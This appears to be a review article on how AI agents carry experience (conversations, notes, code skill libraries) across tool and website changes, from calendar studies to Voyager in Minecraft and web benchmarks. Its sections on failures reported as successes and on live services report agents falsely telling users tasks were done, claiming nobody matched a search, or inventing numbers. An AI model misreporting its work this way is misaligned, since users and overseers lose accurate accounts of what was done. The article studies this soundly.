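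| Documentation | What changed | No experience | Valid | Outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Meaning of a number | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Complete | Field or value, listed only in the documentation | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| Complete | Field or value, listed in the tool definition | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Complete | Meaning of a number | 88 | 100 | 42 |

When the documentation was incomplete, agents without experience had to guess. They succeeded in every run where January was month 1 and in 40% of runs where it was month 0. Real software has this kind of ambiguity too. For instance, across Todoist's own reference and two MCP servers for Todoist, the highest task priority is 1 in some places and 4 in others.

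The fall from 63% to 23% looks worse for the agents than it is, because in these runs the user's earlier request stated what the numbers meant, for example that priority 4 was the highest. Nothing in the final request, the tool definition or the documentation contradicted that. A person would probably have relied on it too, and could have found the mistake only by looking at the stored result. The researchers also preregistered most of the conditions with complete documentation but none of those with incomplete documentation.

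The 49% is better evidence of fragility, because the tool definition gave the current field name or values, and every agent without experience used them correctly, with rare exceptions. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Turowski, 2026) found a similar effect in a test without tools. Models answered questions from four retrieved statements, one of which was the current fact. Replacing an unrelated statement with an outdated version of that fact lowered accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only to 87.8% for the larger and newer Qwen3-14B.

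One change did no harm. The mail client's two versions had different default recipients for replies, but agents with outdated experience stated the recipients explicitly and succeeded every time.

### No lookup, the old call, no check

Experience with the tool made agents much less likely to check its documentation. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it before their first write in every run, while agents with experience did so in at most 6% of runs in any condition, whether their experience was valid or outdated. Their written reasoning also referred to the earlier task about equally often in both cases. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash detected that the schema no longer listed `duration_minutes` but kept the field: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

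In 183 of the 350 runs with complete documentation, typed tool definitions and outdated experience, the agent looked nothing up, made the old call, didn't check the result and failed. In another 97, it also began with the old call but then read the stored state, and 94 of these runs succeeded.

How often an agent recovered depended on the model. Qwen3.8-Flash used the old form in 88% of these runs, but it read back the result after every write and completed every task. MiniMax-M3 never read back its results and completed 5% of the tasks. The other four models completed between 25% and 70%. With incomplete documentation, the average completion rate of 23% does not represent any single model, because Qwen3.8-Flash completed 93% of the tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash 40% and the remaining four at most 2%.

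These are mostly smaller or cheaper models, and they ran in a bare loop with a two-sentence system prompt. The researchers did not test a stronger model, which might read the definition more carefully, or a harness with its own verification step, which might catch the error.

When a change appears in the tool definition, a harness could also check each call against the current schema. Strict mode should prevent the model from writing the old field name. Xu and colleagues didn't test a service that rejects unknown fields, but such an error would at least make the failure visible. None of these measures would help when the meaning of a number changes, because 1 and 4 are valid priorities in both versions.

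### Failures reported as successes

With complete documentation and outdated experience, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message that the task was done. With incomplete documentation, the share was 92%. The agents had some basis for reporting success, because the service had confirmed that it accepted the call. But this confirmation didn't show what the service had stored, and the agents reported details, such as the participants, without verifying them.

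Agents also claim success when no silent change has misled them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight models. Agents claimed to have finished the job in 45% of failed airline tasks and 48% of failed retail tasks. Across both kinds of task, the share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain in its reasoning why an action should have worked without checking that it had.

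In telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the result independently, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, but telecom was the only set of tasks with such a check, and it may differ from the rest in other ways.

Having another language model read the record is a poor substitute for checking the stored state. Advani tried five models as judges with several prompts. The best had about a 64% chance of rating a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete.

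Removing a tool can have a similar effect. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers withdrew a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments, although the step was still undone. Because the researchers made both changes together, the result doesn't show which one misled the agents.

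### Conversations, notes and skills

Agents often carry experience into a new session as notes or code, so Xu and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of memory. They made the final request depend on the earlier one, which might name two people as the user's review panel before the final request asked for a meeting "with my review panel". Without the earlier task, agents completed only 3% to 10% of these requests. The table shows the success rate with memory and how often the first write used the old form after a change.

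| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid | Outdated | Old form in first write |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | 100 | 47 | 83 |
| A memory file it wrote | 99 | 72 | 37 |
| The three most relevant notes from that file | 96 | 76 | 27 |
| A reusable script, with a note | 91 | 61 | 71 |

Every form of memory became less useful, though in these tasks even outdated memory was far better than none. The agents nearly always remembered the right people or values and went wrong only in how they passed them to the tool.

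Notes did less harm than the full conversation. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value. Agents with notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents with the conversation. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that general notes carry over to new tasks better than full records. A script may be riskier because an agent that runs it unchanged repeats the old call.

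MCP allows a server to replace its tool definitions during a session, but most updates are likely to happen between sessions. So the loss of 20 to 30 points with notes or scripts is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the loss of 53 points in a single conversation.

More experience made the problem worse. After a change, the success rate was 46% with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three and 26% with ten, while agents with valid experience stayed at 97% or above. Xiong and colleagues call this kind of copying experience-following, though here the tool had changed since the earlier tasks. In the online shops of Li and colleagues, records from an earlier version often did similar harm.

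### Notices, documentation and checks

The researchers tried several remedies, all with the outdated experience in the conversation. For comparison, an agent with valid experience needed about three model calls per task.

| Documentation | Added by the researchers | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | 46 | 4.0 |
| Complete | Version number and update notice | 50 | 3.9 |
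| Complete | System prompt: read the documentation first | 29 | 4.0 |
| Complete | Same instruction beside the request | 99 | 3.7 |
| Complete | Documentation in the system prompt | 54 | 3.5 |
| Complete | Documentation beside the request | 99 | 2.9 |
| Complete | Service returns what it stored | 79 | 4.6 |
| Complete | Instruction to check the stored result | 91 | 6.5 |
| Incomplete | Nothing | 23 | 4.8 |
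| Incomplete | Beside the request: read the documentation first | 25 | 5.1 |
| Incomplete | Instruction to check the stored result | 69 | 10.6 |

The update notice gave the date of the update and referred agents to the documentation, which they looked up in only 7% of runs. The notice was in the tool descriptions, where even the full documentation raised success to only 55%, so a notice beside the request might work better.

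Agents did worse with the instruction in the system prompt than with no instruction. In the earlier task, 98% of them followed it and searched the documentation, but only 4% searched again in the final task. They may have done worse because the conversation now contained the old documentation as well as the old call. Placing the same sentence beside the final request made every agent search. This barely helped when the documentation lacked the answer, because agents found only the range of the number and kept using its old meaning.

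When the agent's experience with the tool was still valid, placing the instruction to read the documentation beside the request raised the average number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and used 40% more input tokens, with no gain in success.

Checking the result works even when the documentation is incomplete, because the read tools show the priority as "Highest" or the day as "Tuesday", so the agent can try other numbers until the stored value is right. This takes more than twice as many model calls as an agent with valid experience needs. Some of the extra calls go to correcting the mistake, and the researchers didn't measure how many the instruction to check adds when the tool hasn't changed. Checking also worked less well for some models, and with incomplete documentation Muse-Glimmer-30B still completed only 21% of the tasks.

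The instruction to check worked when placed in the system prompt, but the instruction to read the documentation did not. This may be because an agent treats one reading of the documentation as enough, whereas every write produces a new result to check.

The owner of a service can make checking easier by returning the stored object after every write. This raised success to 79% and added no model calls when the agent's experience was still valid. But the agent still has to read the reply, and in 59 of the 77 remaining failures the returned object showed the error and the agent did nothing about it.

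### Histories written by researchers

Many studies of agent memory give the agent an earlier conversation that the researchers wrote. Xu and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the agent's own earlier task with one of two written versions. In the first, an imaginary agent makes the correct call, reads back the stored result and confirms it. The second leaves out the check.

| Earlier task | Read back in the final task | Success after the change |
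|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 30 | 46 |
| Written, with a check | 84 | 88 |
| Written, without a check | 17 | 58 |

The agents copied the check along with the old call, then used it to correct the call. A study that used the first written version would have measured a loss of 11 points from outdated experience, about a fifth of the 54 points that agents lost with their own experience. A researcher who writes an example that ends with a confirmation can unintentionally hide most of the problem.

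The check doesn't explain the whole improvement, because even without it agents did 12 points better with a written history than with their own, although they read back less often. The paper doesn't explain why. For developers, the 88% result suggests that a worked example that includes a check could work nearly as well as an explicit instruction.

### Real services that accept wrong calls

All these results depend on services that accept an outdated call without returning an error. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how live commercial services respond to plausible mistakes, such as `vice_president` where the service expects `vp`. It scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. Among the calls that the service didn't interpret correctly, all 111 returned an error when the schema stated the rule in a form that software can check, such as a list of allowed values.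 When only the written description stated the rule, 44 of 61 failed without one.

The researchers reached every vendor through one gateway that checks calls against the schema. The gateway produced 110 of the 111 errors, so the errors don't show that vendors are careful. Calls that broke a rule stated only in prose passed the gateway's check and reached the vendor.

Some silent failures are hard to spot even when someone checks the result. One people-search service requires a company-size range of 51 to 200 to be written as "51,200". A search for vice-presidents returned 28,417 people with that format and 160,884 with "51-200", the same number as with no size limit.

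The closest match to the renamed field is a small side test in which the researchers sent five services a parameter that was not in the schema. Four ignored it and returned normal results. This shows that real services do this, but five cases are too few to show how common it is. All the services tested were also cheap, read-only ones available through Monid, a company with which the researchers are affiliated. Services that create events or payments might be stricter.

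Silent failures also mislead agents that have no memory of a tool. One description in the SilentProbe tests gave "executive" as an example of a department but did not list the other 17 accepted values. Across twelve models, all 88 attempts used an unaccepted value, and the service returned no results and no error. In longer tests, 94 runs ended with such an empty result. The agents tried another value in 11 of these runs and never recovered. One tried "security" and then "infosec", but the accepted term was "it". In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% it invented a number. Listing the accepted values in the schema reduced wrong choices from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89.

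Tools do change in ways that would mislead an agent that remembers how they used to work. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares two releases of GitHub's MCP server. A call to create a repository that gives only its name makes a public repository in version 1.3 and a private one in version 1.4. An agent that had learned on the newer version to leave out the privacy setting would publish the user's code if the operator went back to the older one. A call that included `private: true` had the same effect in both versions, so stating important settings explicitly is a partial defence, as it was with the mail replies.

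How often such changes happen is less clear. Liu and colleagues counted modified and removed tools on MCP servers, but not all of those changes were silent. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 40.6% of the servers with several versions in the public MCP registry had changed silently, for example through a new description or a move to another host under the same name. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so it can't show whether a tool's arguments changed.

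Version numbers don't reliably warn of a change either. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the same calls to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses although their servers' version numbers stayed the same. Three of these report the weather or air quality, which change anyway, and one recommends documentation pages. The other three worded their error messages differently after a reinstallation changed the version of a software library. None of the seven is known to have changed the name or meaning of an argument, so the study doesn't show how often a remembered call would stop working.

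## Voyager: a library of code skills in Minecraft

An agent can also keep its experience as programs. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing code, storing the programs that worked and calling them from later ones. The stored programs helped the agent in a new world and helped a second agent somewhat, but the game's rules, the programming interface and the model stayed the same in both tests. The method also worked with other models in later Minecraft tests. In a simpler game, one group found that an agent did no better with the library than without it.

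### One skill, from proposal to reuse

Minecraft has no set goal. Players gather materials and craft them into tools, which let them reach better materials. Voyager plays by running JavaScript programs that GPT-4 writes, without seeing the screen or pressing keys. The programs call functions such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, which the researchers built on Mineflayer, a programming interface for the game.

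Suppose the agent has just made a wooden pickaxe. GPT-4 first acts as the curriculum. It reads the agent's inventory, surroundings and past tasks, and proposes a new task that isn't too hard, such as mining 8 cobblestones. In a separate call, GPT-4 writes a program for it. This is a simplified version of an example in the paper's prompts:

```js
async function mineCobblestone(bot) {
  if (!has(bot, "wooden_pickaxe"))
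    await craftWoodenPickaxe(bot);   // an earlier skill
  await hold(bot, "wooden_pickaxe");
  await exploreUntil(bot, direction, 60, stoneIsNear);
  await mineBlock(bot, "stone", 8);  // supplied by the researchers
}
```

The harness runs the program and adds any errors and game messages to the prompt, such as a message that the agent needs two more planks. Another GPT-4 call, the critic, reads the agent's final inventory and decides whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the critic suggests a fix and GPT-4 rewrites the program. After four failed rounds, the curriculum proposes a different task.

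When the critic passes a program, GPT-3.5 describes it in up to six sentences. An embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and the library stores the program under that list. Later the curriculum might propose making a furnace, which takes 8 cobblestones. GPT-3.5 drafts general advice for the task, and the harness uses this advice and the game's feedback to find the five skills with the closest descriptions. The harness puts their code in the prompt, so GPT-4 can call `mineCobblestone(bot)` without working out the steps again.

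### Items, tools and missing parts

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times for 160 rounds of code writing. Voyager found between 58 and 67 different items per run. AutoGPT, an agent that splits a goal into subgoals, found between 11 and 25, and versions of ReAct and Reflexion adapted to write code found 2 to 5. These gaps are weak evidence of the library's effect, because only Voyager had a curriculum, and the researchers told the other agents only to explore and get as many items as possible.

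Removing parts of Voyager is more informative:

- With tasks in random order, the agent found 93% fewer items, since many tasks came before it had the tools for them.
- Without the critic, it found 73% fewer. This version also spent all four rounds on every task, so it could attempt only 40 tasks, and some of the loss is wasted time.
- With GPT-3.5 writing the code, it found less than a fifth as many items.
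- Without the library, it kept pace at first but found few new items in the later stages.

The library had less effect on how quickly the agent obtained better tools. Voyager took an average of 21 rounds to make its first iron tool with the library and 29 without it, a difference of about one standard error. One of the three runs with the library reached a diamond tool, and none of the three without it did.

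### The same library in a new world

To test whether the skills could be reused, the researchers put Voyager in a newly generated world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, with three attempts at each and up to 50 rounds per attempt. They also gave Voyager's library to AutoGPT. The table shows the number of successful attempts, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
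|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 3 (19) | 3 (18) | 3 (21) | 3 (18) |
| Voyager without library | 2 (36) | 3 (30) | 3 (27) | 3 (26) |
| AutoGPT with library | 1 (39) | 1 (30) | 0 | 2 (30) |
| AutoGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The library mostly saved Voyager time. The agent succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it, but needed 22% to 47% fewer rounds with it. AutoGPT had no successes without the library and four out of 12 with it. If the attempts were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

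The version of AutoGPT in this test resembled Voyager because Wang and colleagues had rebuilt it to use GPT-4, write code for the same functions and receive the same feedback. The test shows that an agent can reuse these programs in a new world, and suggests that a differently organised agent can too, as long as both use the same interface. It doesn't show that the skills transfer to other tools, protocols or models. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents for physical tasks, concludes that such a library can remain useful after the agent that built it is no longer in use, but the programs would still need the functions they call.

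*Lomekwi* (2026) points out that GPT-4 had already learned the basics of Minecraft in training, such as which items zombies drop. This probably explains why Voyager did so well without its library. Stored skills might matter more in a game with unfamiliar rules.

Some skills also depend on the agent's situation when it wrote them. GPT-4's prompt includes an instruction not to assume that the agent has particular items, but one of the printed programs equips an iron pickaxe without checking for one. An agent that called this program with an empty inventory would probably get an error, and GPT-4 would have to add the missing steps.

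### Four ways a change could break it

Wang and colleagues tested one of the four most obvious weak points by having a weaker model write the code. GPT-4 still ran the curriculum and the critic, so the large loss in performance came from the weaker model's programs.

The effect of rewording a skill's description can only be inferred. In 309 searches, the right skill came first 80.2% of the time and was among the top five 96.5% of the time. But GPT-3.5 wrote both the descriptions and the advice used to search them, which may have made them easier to match. A vaguer description, or one written by another model, could push the right skill out of the top five. Judging by the runs without a library, this would mostly slow the agent down, because GPT-4 could write the program again.

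The effect of changing a function can also only be inferred. If `mineBlock` were renamed, every skill that calls it would fail, and so would the skills built on those. The error would at least reveal the problem, and GPT-4 could write a corrected program if the prompt listed the new name. However, Voyager only adds skills to its library, so the broken ones would stay there, and later searches could find them.

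A change that causes no error could be harder to detect, as it was for the agents that reused calendar scripts. In `craftItem(bot, "oak_planks", 2)`, the 2 is the number of times to make the recipe, so the call produces 8 planks. If the 2 came to mean two planks, old skills would still run but would make too few. The critic would detect the shortage only if it affected the final inventory.

Wang and colleagues removed the critic but didn't measure how often it passes a failed program, so the effect of a false pass is also an inference. The critic sees only the agent's state after the program has run. In one of the prompt's examples, it accepts rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the agent killed a zombie. If the flesh came from an earlier kill, a program that did nothing could pass and enter the library. In the one mistake the researchers describe, the critic rejected a success because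 it didn't accept a spider's string as proof that the agent had beaten the spider.

Later systems check skills differently. Lifelong Robot Library Learning, which applies the idea of a skill library to robots, stores a solution only if it passes a code check of the simulator's state, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite*. Voyager's curriculum avoids tasks that involve building because text can't show whether a structure is right. *VoyagerVision* (2025) adds image input to the agent.

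### Other models in Minecraft

Wang and colleagues reran Voyager with a second version of GPT-4 and got about the same performance. Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, tested a larger change by running Voyager's published code with GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model. They compared Voyager with their own agent, PSN, which also stores programs. Unlike Voyager, PSN traces a failure to the skills responsible, repairs them and merges duplicates. The table gives the average number of rounds before the first tool of each material, with the share of successful runs in brackets.

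| Agent and model | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, GPT-4 (2023) | 6 (3/3) | 11 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 102 (1/3) |
| Voyager, GPT-5-mini | 6 (6/6) | 13 (6/6) | 34 (6/6) | 99 (2/6) |
| Voyager, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 9 (6/6) | 24 (6/6) | 60 (4/6) | 94 (1/6) |
| PSN, GPT-5-mini | 5 (6/6) | 10 (6/6) | 22 (6/6) | 35 (6/6) |
| PSN, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7 (6/6) | 18 (6/6) | 38 (6/6) | 49 (6/6) |

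Voyager's method worked with both models, though more slowly with Qwen. Each run built its own library, so this doesn't test whether skills written by one model help another. PSN's lead on diamond tools seems to come largely from repairing skills, because a version without repairs made none in three runs. PSN also used about 3.5 times as many tokens per task as Voyager.

A related agent, Odyssey, gives better evidence of reuse across models. Its developers wrote a library, partly carried over from Voyager, that included 183 composite skills. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model largely failed to write working code without this library. When Shi and colleagues loaded the 183 skills into their own framework, with Qwen3-Coder as the planner, the agent reached each of six subgoals on the first attempt in all three trials. A tested program runs the same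 way whichever model calls it, so the model only has to choose the right one. But people had written and tested these skills, and the game and its interface stayed the same.

A stored program doesn't guarantee that the agent can still do the task. Wang and colleagues expected the library to reduce forgetting, but Shi and colleagues found that as Voyager learned new tasks, it increasingly failed ones it had already mastered. Since the agent doesn't edit its old programs, it may have been retrieving the wrong ones or using them in the wrong situation.

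Shi and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 reorganise a Voyager library of 58 skills to remove repeated code. On a fixed series of tasks, the agent with the new library succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 85% for PSN. These rates match 11 successes in 16 attempts and 11 in 13, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers report no score for the original library on these tasks, so it is unclear whether the reorganisation helped or hurt.

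### A simpler game with different actions

In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Voyager's method in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. An agent's score is the share of 22 achievements it unlocks, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. When Voyager dies in Minecraft, it revives with its items and can retry the task, but in this test death ended the episode and the next one began in a new world. The agent, using GPT-5.4-mini, practised for 200 episodes and then played 30 test worlds.

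Voyager scored lowest of the methods compared. The researchers tested whether its library had grown too large by taking one with 909 skills and showing the agent only the most recent ones. The agent scored 15.3% with the whole library and 17.3% with no library. Its scores ranged from 12.4% to 17.4% with between 50 and 800 visible skills, with no clear trend. The test used one library and 30 episodes, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the skills helped or that having fewer would solve the problem.

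Huang and colleagues put more blame on what the skills contained. One library had 212 nearly identical programs for collecting a single log. The agent also wrote separate programs for collecting wood with a zombie in front and with a zombie to the east, because it couldn't add a general defence to an existing skill. When the researchers trained new libraries in worlds with no zombies, Voyager's performance relative to an agent without skills was better than with the normal number of zombies or twice as many.

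Shi and colleagues also ran Voyager in Crafter, where it earned steadier rewards than agents that only planned, although less than PSN. They had first written functions for Crafter that resembled Mineflayer's, whereas Huang and colleagues provided 18 basic actions, such as moving one step north. In Minecraft, a single call to `mineBlock` finds the blocks, walks to them and collects them. Voyager may need such high-level functions to write skills worth reusing, but the two studies also used different models and measures, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

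## Reusing learned skills on changed websites, new tasks and other models

Voyager's skills kept working in a new Minecraft world, where the functions they called were unchanged. Skills for websites and office work often face larger changes, such as a redesigned site, a task that only partly resembles the last one, or a switch to a cheaper model. In tests from 2026, agents with stored skills did much worse on changed websites, but most of the agents rarely used their skills, so the skills can't explain the whole loss. On new tasks, skills drawn from one part of an earlier task helped slightly on average, while skills drawn from the whole task lowered performance. In six of eight tests, skills that helped a strong model lowered weaker models' scores until researchers rewrote them.

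### Old skills on a newer website

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested stored skills on 355 tasks in GitLab (software project hosting), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (web publishing). Agents learned their skills on an old version of each site, then attempted the tasks on both that version and a new one with matching data. GitLab moved from a 2019 release to a 2023 one and Magento from version 1.9 to 2.4, while WordPress only got a new theme.

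The researchers also added two disturbances to each version. One changed the pages' styling and the hidden labels that software uses to find buttons. The other covered the page with a pop-up that blocked every click until the agent closed it.

The study compared four ways of learning skills. AWM writes workflows as text and puts them in the prompt. ASI turns successful runs into Python functions that the agent can call. SkillWeaver explores a site by itself and writes functions for what it finds, and WALT turns the site's own features into tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three models, and the number of skill calls per task.

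| Method | Old version | New version | New, altered pages | New, pop-up | Skill calls, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1 | 41.3 | 37.7 | 16.9 | none possible |
| ASI | 53.7 | 41.8 | 33.2 | 15.8 | 0.18 → 0.10 |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1 | 17.8 | 13.9 | 9.7 | 1.13 → 1.45 |
| WALT | 46.8 | 41.2 | 32.7 | 19.1 | 0.05 → 0.08 |

Chen and colleagues attribute these losses to skills that no longer fit the page, but this does not fully explain ASI's loss. On the new version, the pop-up lowered ASI's success rate by 26 percentage points. ASI called a skill in at most 10% of runs without the pop-up and at most 5% with it, so at least 11 of those points come from tasks on which it called no skill in either condition. A pop-up that blocks every click would also stop an agent that had never learned a skill. In one run, the agent's clicks timed out and it asked whether it could proceed, but it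 never closed the pop-up.

The main comparison doesn't include an agent without skills, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss the skills caused. SkillWeaver, the only method that called skills more than once per task, lost half its score on the new version, while the others lost between 12% and 22%. Its heavier reliance on old skills may have caused the larger loss, but SkillWeaver also uses its own harness, and only about 2% of its skill calls on the new version failed.

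The two versions of a site may also differ in difficulty. With GPT-5 mini, AWM solved 32.5% of the Magento tasks on the old version and 49.1% on the new one, even though its workflows came from the old one, so the new version was probably easier for this agent. Learning skills on the new version and testing them on the old one would help separate the site's difficulty from how well the skills fit.

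Some failures do seem to come from skills learned earlier. One task asked for the total of the last five completed orders. On the old version of Magento, the agent opened the list of orders and found the right total in five steps. On the new version, it ran its reporting step immediately and gave an out-of-date figure. Such a skill is a form of outdated memory, like the calendar calls that agents repeated after a silent change.

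### Relearning the skills, or choosing actions more carefully

Chen and colleagues also had ASI learn a new set of skills on the new version of Magento, which should help if the old skills were the main problem. With the new skills, it solved 35.1% of the tasks with altered pages and 14.9% with pop-ups, compared with 36.8% and 16.7% with the old set. They conclude that no fixed set of skills can prepare an agent for a pop-up. But each gap is only two tasks out of 114, and replacing the skills probably made little difference because GPT-5 mini called an ASI skill in at most 5% of tasks under these conditions. The researchers did not report how the new skills did on the undisturbed new version, where they had the best chance of helping.

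Their own remedy leaves the skills alone and changes how the agent picks its next action:

1. The model proposes two actions, one of which may be a skill call.
2. Software checks in the browser whether each action's target exists, is visible and enabled, and has nothing covering it.
3. A fixed formula scores both actions for relevance, readiness and risk.
4. The model sees this evidence and chooses between them.

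With the same ASI skills, average success rose from 37.90% to 41.26%, with gains under all six conditions. Part of the gain is unrelated to website changes, because success also rose by 3.9 points on the old version with no disturbance. In a Magento test averaged over three runs, the method gained 6 to 16 points on the old version but less than 2 on the new one. It also raised AWM's score on Magento by 8 points, although AWM has no skills to call.

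Most of the improvement seems to come from having the agent compare two proposals for each action. In another Magento test, the agent succeeded 32.7% of the time when it took its first proposal and 37.0% when it compared two proposals without any browser checks. Adding the checks raised success to 39.2%. When the software picked one of the two actions at random, success fell to 8.1%.

### Skills for part of a task

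Suppose an agent has found a free half hour, booked it with Dana and emailed her an agenda. It could store the whole job as one skill, or as separate skills for finding a slot, creating an event and sending an email. If the next user wants to email Grace a report, the agent can reuse only the skill for sending an email.

In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches with 11 models on 809 tasks in everyday apps, office documents and data analysis. One agent worked through each task in a single run and stored one skill from it. The other planned one subtask at a time and stored a skill from each. Both stored skills as either text notes or Python functions. Before each task or subtask, the harness added the five skills with the most relevant descriptions to the context. The table gives average success across the three benchmarks, with separate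 rows for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model.

| Source of each skill | Models | No skills | Text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | All 11 | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtask | All 11 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |
| Whole task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 57.7 | 56.4 |
| Subtask | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6 | 64.0 | 66.2 |

The second agent also had a planner, so the fair baseline for each agent is the same agent without skills. Skills from whole tasks lowered average success, while skills from subtasks raised it. The first agent did better with the second agent's skills than with its own on every benchmark, so the source of the skills seems to matter apart from the planner.

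The averages hide large differences between models. With code skills from whole tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 27.3% to 1.0% on the app tasks and from 32.3% to 5.0% on the office tasks. This model accounts for nearly half of the average loss of 4.1 points. But with text skills from whole tasks, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 7.4% to 18.0% on the app tasks.

Text skills did better than code skills on average, but not for Gemini with skills from subtasks. On the app tasks, Gemini scored 77.5% with code, 72.4% with text and 68.3% without skills. A developer with a strong model would have to test both formats.

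### A score for how reusable a skill is

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to estimate a skill's value without running the agent. An embedding model first measures the similarity c_j between the skill and each of N task descriptions. The score has two parts:

- Specificity is the probability that the skill's highest similarity to any task is at least as high as the similarity between two randomly chosen tasks.
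- Abstractness is exp(H)/N, where H is the entropy of softmax(c/0.1). The softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and exp(H) is roughly the number of tasks over which those shares spread.

A skill for booking Dana's half hour would be specific but not abstract. A note to work carefully might be about equally close to every task, which would make it abstract, but not close enough to any of them to be specific. The utility score multiplies specificity by abstractness, so a skill needs both to score well.

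The agent succeeded more often on tasks for which it retrieved higher-scoring skills. From the lowest-scoring group of tasks to the highest, success rose from 14.0% to 24.5% with skills from whole tasks and from 22.8% to 31.0% with skills from subtasks. This could be partly because tasks that resemble many others may be easier. The agent also did better in a rerun with only the higher-scoring half of its skills than with only the lower-scoring half, which is stronger evidence than the comparison between tasks. However, the score doesn't measure whether a skill is correct. Correcting an outdated field name in a calendar skill, for example, would hardly change the skill's similarity to any task.

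### Code from several successful runs

The poor average for code skills may be due as much to how the agents made them as to the format. Each function in that study came from a single run, which may have failed, and the software removed only functions that didn't load or that duplicated others. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds code skills from patterns that recur in successful runs and tests each skill on other tasks before the agent can use it.

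For example, one household run might search two drawers, a desk and a bed before finding a book, while another searches two shelves and two drawers before finding a mug. The commands differ, but both runs follow the same procedure:

```
find_and_take(object, places):
    for each place in places:
        go to the place
        if it can be opened, open it
        if the object is there, take it and stop
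```

A language model rewrites each run as a program with loops and variables, then divides the program into subtasks. The method groups subtasks that share a structure and writes one function for each common group. It discards functions that still fail the tests after several repairs.

Guo and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer steps in ALFWorld and on WebArena's websites, across models of different sizes. Skills from a stronger model also helped smaller ones, as did the tested programs in the Minecraft library Odyssey. In this household example, the smaller model only has to name the object and call the function.

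The method assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The function above would still work in a new house, but not if the command for opening a drawer changed.

### Skills written around a stronger model

Many published skills are instructions rather than finished programs, so their effect depends on what the model adds. In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave strong and weak models the same public skills, including Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill. GPT-5.4 gained 4 to 8.5 points from them on three benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that weaker models solved.

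| Model | Tasks | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Adapted skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Spreadsheets | 15.5 | 25.5 | 36.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Treasury documents | 17.1 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Data analysis | 74.7 | 68.7 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Spreadsheets | 48.0 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Treasury documents | 21.4 | 14.3 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
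| GPT-5.4 mini | Data analysis | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Spreadsheets | 22.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Data analysis | 19.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

The original skill did worse than no skill in six of the eight rows. Some of these losses are small, such as GPT-4.1 mini getting six fewer Treasury questions right out of 70. Qwen3.5-2B fell from 29 successes to 11 out of 150, a drop of about three standard errors.

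Lan and colleagues suggest that a strong model carries out steps that the skill doesn't mention. In one run, GPT-4.1 mini treated a workbook as finished once its formulas had recalculated without an error, and didn't reopen it to check the cells it had changed. The researchers therefore ran a strong and a weak model on the same 20 training tasks and had a language model turn both sets of runs into lists of labelled steps. Another model looked for steps that the weak model had left out, done badly or put in the wrong order, and a third edited the skill to spell them out. After up to six rounds, the researchers kept the version of the skill that did best on 30 further tasks.

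The adapted skill beat both the original skill and using no skill in every row. EvoSkill, an earlier method that revises a skill using only the agent's own failures, also beat the original in every row, but it beat using no skill in only five. The adapted skill outscored EvoSkill by 12 points for GPT-4.1 mini on spreadsheets and by at most 9 points elsewhere, with a tie in one row.

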